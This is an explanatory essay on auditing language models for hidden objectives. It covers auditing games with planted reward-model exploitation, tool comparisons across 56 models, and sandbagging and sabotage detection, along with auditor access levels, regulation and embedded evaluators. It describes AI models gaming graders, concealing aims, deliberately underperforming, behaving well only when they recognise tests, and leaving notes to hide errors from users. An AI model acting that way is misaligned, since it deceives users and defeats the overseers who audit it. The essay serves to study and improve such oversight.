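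A complete list of a system's parts and connections can still fail to explain its behaviour. He et al. point out that scientists have mapped every neuron and connection in the worm *C. elegans* but cannot tell from the map alone how its behaviour arises. They also repeat Marr's remark that someone trying to understand flight should start with aerodynamics, not feathers. In their view, circuit studies establish how structure causes behaviour, but researchers also need to analyse the behaviour itself and the algorithm behind it. The attribution graph for 36 + 59 made sense only when people who understood addition grouped the features into two paths.

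Rabiza also says that, because mechanisms contain smaller mechanisms, practical considerations and stakeholders' interests determine where a description should stop. This fits Zednik's framework well. Which parts of the model are worth describing depends on the purpose, but the description still has to be tested by intervention. A reliable probe is enough for an engineer who only has to block harmful prompts. An engineer who has to find out why the model obeys some of those prompts needs more than an accurate probe, and a graph that works for one prompt in four may be the best available place to start.

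## Auditors searching a model for a hidden objective

An auditor may not know what is wrong with a language model, or whether anything is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could succeed without that knowledge. They trained a model to pursue an aim it would not reveal, then asked teams who knew nothing about its training to investigate it, an exercise they called an auditing game.

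### A model that played to its graders

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that scores answers roughly as human raters would. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot can learn to exploit these instead of giving good answers. Marks and colleagues invented dozens of such mistakes, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained a language model on made-up documents describing the mistakes, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also began to exploit others that were described only in the documents. It had apparently learned a general aim of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly, rather than just a set of habits. The researchers also trained it to conceal this aim.

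Three of the four teams could examine the model's internal activity and search its training data, while the fourth could only send it messages and read the replies. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first three teams found the objective and the fourth did not.

The successful teams used sparse autoencoders to study the model's internal features, searched the training data, and tried to provoke the model into revealing its objective. Marks and colleagues also described getting around the model's training by having it write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The model had learned to keep its objective out of its replies, but this training did not fully carry over to text it wrote as the user.

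The fourth team lacked both the training data and the internal activity, so its failure doesn't show which of the two it needed, and a single team could have failed for other reasons. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, provides better evidence from AI agents that replayed the same game many times. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, often because it fixated on an early guess. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the figure rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and a program that searched the training data by meaning were both key to success. But the researchers had developed the agents on this same game, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

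### What the auditors had to explain

Zednik expects examiners to ask mainly why-questions, but this audit also involves a how-question. If an auditor notices that the model puts chocolate in a savoury stew, that is part of an answer to a what-question, and so is a list of 50 similar oddities. To answer the why-question, the auditor has to find the pattern behind them, which here is the supposed connection between a high score and chocolate or some other feature of an answer. Someone who knows this connection can predict oddities that nobody has tested for.

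The most direct answer to the why-question was in the training data, because the documents described the regularity in plain words. The auditors who read them were "looking out" at the environment where the model had learned, as Zednik recommends.

The auditors could not learn from the documents how the model used what it had read. It might use its information about reward models each time it writes a recipe, or it might have acquired a habit of adding chocolate. A developer could train away a habit, but an aim would probably show up again in other answers. Features for reward models that are active while the model writes a recipe suggest an aim, though only an intervention can show that they affect the recipe. The model also used mistakes it had only read about, which suggests an aim too, and researchers can observe this without looking inside the model.

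An examiner who only has to report what is wrong with a model may therefore need no more than an answer to the why-question. Certifying that a model is safe is harder. One model might behave well in every test because it has no harmful aim, and another because it has learned to recognise tests. Their test outputs would be identical, like those of the two lamp networks, but they could behave very differently in use. To tell them apart before then, the examiner would need to know what goes on inside them.

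### Comparing tools on 56 models

Testing tools on a single planted objective gives little evidence about which ones work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models to search. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, or giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on documents that described it or on conversations that demonstrated it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess.

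An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and Sheshadri and colleagues counted a success if any guess described the planted behaviour. The table shows some of the results.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate (%) |
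|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Continuing plain text outside the chat format | 58.0 |
| Writing the user's next message | 53.2 |
| Continuing a reply that someone else has begun | 51.6 |
| Reports from an automated tester (Petri) | 30.9 |
| Altering internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3 |

The three best tools work without access to the model's internals. Much of their success came from a helper model that wrote many varied prompts. Without it, they were no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent used them badly or not at all.

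Tools that use internal activity helped only with some models. The tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had received the weaker training against confessing. With the stronger training, the tools lowered it by three to four percentage points. Marks and colleagues' model had also learned from documents, which may explain why interpretability looked more useful in the original game.

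On average, sparse autoencoders provided little benefit for any type of model, but they sometimes gave the agent a good lead. In one group of models, the planted behaviour was scepticism towards laws regulating AI. The agent found it in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features for regulation and criticism of government suggested what to ask about. Two of the tools that need no internal access did better, with 15 of 16. In another case, the model cheated on programming tests, and the autoencoder found clearly labelled features for the input and output formats of programming problems. The agent failed to turn this good clue into the right hypothesis and went on asking general questions about puzzles.

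These results partly measure the skill of the agent, which is a small model. A human expert or a more capable agent might get more from the same features. Some of the audited models may also not show their planted behaviour reliably. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check of 13 models from AuditBench, of which only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than the ordinary model Qwen3-14B did. An auditor may find nothing in the other six because the planted behaviour is weak or absent. Sheshadri and colleagues based their main results on a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and found that all 56 versions showed the planted behaviour more often than the original did.

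### False alarms

Auditors also have to avoid accusing sound models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK's AI Security Institute and others tested this with models that hide what they can do. A dangerous model that did this could look harmless in an evaluation. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed, and another team had to identify them.

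The auditors classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three sound ones. The first team had given the sound models odd behaviors, such as switching languages, to mislead the auditors. Probes on the models' internal activity correctly flagged one underperforming model, but these behaviors also triggered the probes, and the auditors could not tell which readings to trust. When the auditors could also train the models, they classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct example restored the hidden abilities every time, but it sometimes improved sound models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had hidden abilities.

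Auditors did much better in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a blind test of the audit that Anthropic carries out before releasing a model. Three of the five models had learned to sabotage the company's work but not to hide it. One researcher, working with an automated auditing agent, classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent alone caught only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but lost them when it summarised about 2,100 conversations for each model. The researcher found these examples by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

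The two results are compatible because the saboteurs made no attempt to hide, whereas the underperforming models came from a team trying to defeat the auditors. The results suggest that an audit can catch open misbehaviour, but that this success is weak evidence that it would catch a model that conceals what it does.

### Internal analysis before a release

Developers have begun to use these methods on models they intend to sell. In 2025, Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4 for hidden goals and other problems before releasing it. The company's investigating and testing agents found several notable behaviours, including a "spiritual bliss" state, which nobody had planted, in which the model drifted towards mystical language in long conversations.

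Later that year, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (a system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) described a more direct use of internal features. Researchers had noticed the model sometimes writing that it was probably being tested. They found features for content that seems fake or suspicious, and when they suppressed some of these, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in tests. So part of its good behaviour may have depended on recognising the tests. This is a useful answer to a how-question, which counting good and bad outputs would not have provided. But suppressing features can also disturb a model in other ways, so the increase is not a precise measure of how the model would behave if it believed a situation was real.

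Outside testers had much less access. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists what one company gave the UK's AI Security Institute and the testing organisation Apollo Research. Each received an early version of the model to test for deception and similar problems, and could publish its findings only after the company reviewed and possibly redacted them.

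### Whether access to outputs is enough

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that examiners need more than this. They distinguished several kinds of access:

- With *black-box access*, auditors choose inputs and study the outputs.
- With *grey-box access*, they also see some internal information, such as the probabilities of different outputs or the activity of certain units.
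- With *white-box access*, they can use all of the weights and internal activity, and can train the model further.
- With *outside-the-box access*, they can see how the company built and uses the system, including its training data, source code and internal test results.

Auditors with black-box access can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so they can easily miss a failure that occurs in unusual circumstances. They also can't examine a model apart from the filters that block some of its inputs or outputs. A system may pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still rely on a biased rule, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the outputs it covers without fixing the rule. White-box access lets auditors search for failures more efficiently, study the mechanisms behind them, and train the model to bring out dormant abilities. Outside-the-box access helps them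 decide what to test and trace a problem back to the data.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box audits as the necessary minimum because they provide concrete evidence about the system under audit, work for any type of system, and produce results "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. That faithfulness is an advantage over heatmaps and probes, which can misrepresent a model. But the guarantee covers only the inputs the auditors tried, and a model that recognises tests may behave differently on other inputs.

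The experiments partly support each side. In AuditBench, the best tools were black-box, which counts against the idea that auditors always do better with internal access. But those tools bypass the normal chat format, which companies don't usually let customers do. The most effective method for finding underperforming models was to train them, which requires white-box access by Casper and colleagues' definition. And in the original game, the training data contained the clearest statement of the objective. An auditor limited to the public version of a chatbot would have had none of these advantages.

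When auditors get access also matters. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that, without deeper access, governments and outside testers might soon find it difficult to make or verify rigorous safety claims about loss of control. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published in September, added that testing only the finished model would not have prevented that summer's attack on the software company Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack during an internal evaluation, well before any release. Apollo would benefit from the access it recommends, but the example is strong because no test of a finished model can prevent harm during its development.

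### Security and trade secrets

Companies have two main reasons for refusing such access. Someone could steal or leak the weights, and competitors could learn how the company trains its models. While lobbying on the draft AI Act in 2021, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance, such as auditing its inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

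Casper and colleagues propose giving auditors *de facto* white-box access, which means letting them run any analysis on a model through an interface that prevents them from copying its weights. They also suggest that auditors could work at a secure site and that the law could bind them to secrecy, as it does in other audited industries. These measures reduce the risk but don't remove it, since an auditor still learns things that would be valuable to a competitor.

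Zednik's argument that a company owns its data structures and processes is weaker against auditors than against loan applicants. It may be a reason not to publish a model's internal workings, but an auditor who keeps them confidential takes nothing from the owner. The public, however, has to accept the auditor's conclusions without seeing all of the evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents outside evaluators as a substitute for publishing relevant information that could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The company shows this information to evaluators, who then publish their conclusions.

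### What examiners can demand

Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, either to judge whether the developer complies when the documents it has obtained are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks. It can request access through a programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore ask for more than a model's outputs, though much will depend on what it considers appropriate to request.

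Private auditors have weaker rights. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), companies that sign the EU's code of practice for these models must give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. The code is voluntary and does not define "adequate". From January 2028, an Illinois law, SB 315, will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits and publish summaries. But these are compliance audits, so an auditor could confirm that a company followed its safety procedures without searching its models for hidden aims.

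In the meantime, examiners depend largely on companies' promises. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to "embedded" evaluators, who work inside it with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Both companies also signed a White House accord that month, pledging to use outside auditors or evaluators.

The two companies have carried out their promises differently. In October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, reports that the team's six researchers have company laptops and office space, and that Anthropic cannot block what they publish. The company can ask them to remove only a few kinds of information, including customer data and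 details of model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

OpenAI followed in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the assessment, the assessors can use source code, training data and versions of a model saved during training. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, will analyse models while OpenAI trains them. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, so in Zednik's terms it will help the creators as well as examine their work.

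Apollo's terms at OpenAI are narrower than METR's at Anthropic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to undermine the company's control over them or their successors. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, the access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, and OpenAI selects the employees Apollo can talk to. OpenAI may withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical feasibility reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. It can also limit the evidence Apollo publishes. Apollo may explain these limits publicly, which should at least help readers judge how much to trust a favourable report.

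In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement gives them less than the employee-level access Altman had promised, and the reported terms support this.

Access is also of little use if the examiner has reasons to be lenient. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Yet *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work, although the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company.

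### Objectives that nobody planted

In every auditing game, somebody specified the hidden objective. This makes it possible to score the auditors, but also makes the search easier in some ways. Marks and colleagues' training data contained documents describing the objective, and a developer whose model acquired an aim by accident would have no such documents to search. Sheshadri and colleagues add that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of its internal activity, whereas an aim that developed over all of training might be spread more widely. Such an aim might also have no ordinary name, or be a loose collection of tendencies that no single description fits.

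Planted behaviours can also be harder to find. Taylor and colleagues point out that their models had learned to underperform without any reasoning that an auditor could read. A model that worked out for itself when to underperform might leave traces of that reasoning in its chain of thought.

Some evidence suggests that Marks and colleagues chose a realistic kind of objective to plant. Apollo reports that, in its joint work with OpenAI, models increasingly favoured what their graders prefer over what users ask for as reinforcement learning progressed. UA.News reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving notes advising future versions of itself to hide errors from users. These patterns in behaviour do not establish that either tendency comes from a single internal objective like the planted one.

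The hardest result to interpret is an audit that finds nothing. Suppose an examiner thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and uses a method that finds such aims 42% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the method finds nothing, the chance that the model has a hidden aim is

(0.10 × 0.58) / (0.10 × 0.58 + 0.90) ≈ 0.06

The audit has lowered the examiner's estimate only from 10% to 6%. A method that finds 90% of hidden aims would have lowered it to about 1%. Auditing games are valuable because they provide the detection rate for this calculation, but only for planted aims. Nobody yet knows how much higher or lower the rate is for hidden aims that were not planted.
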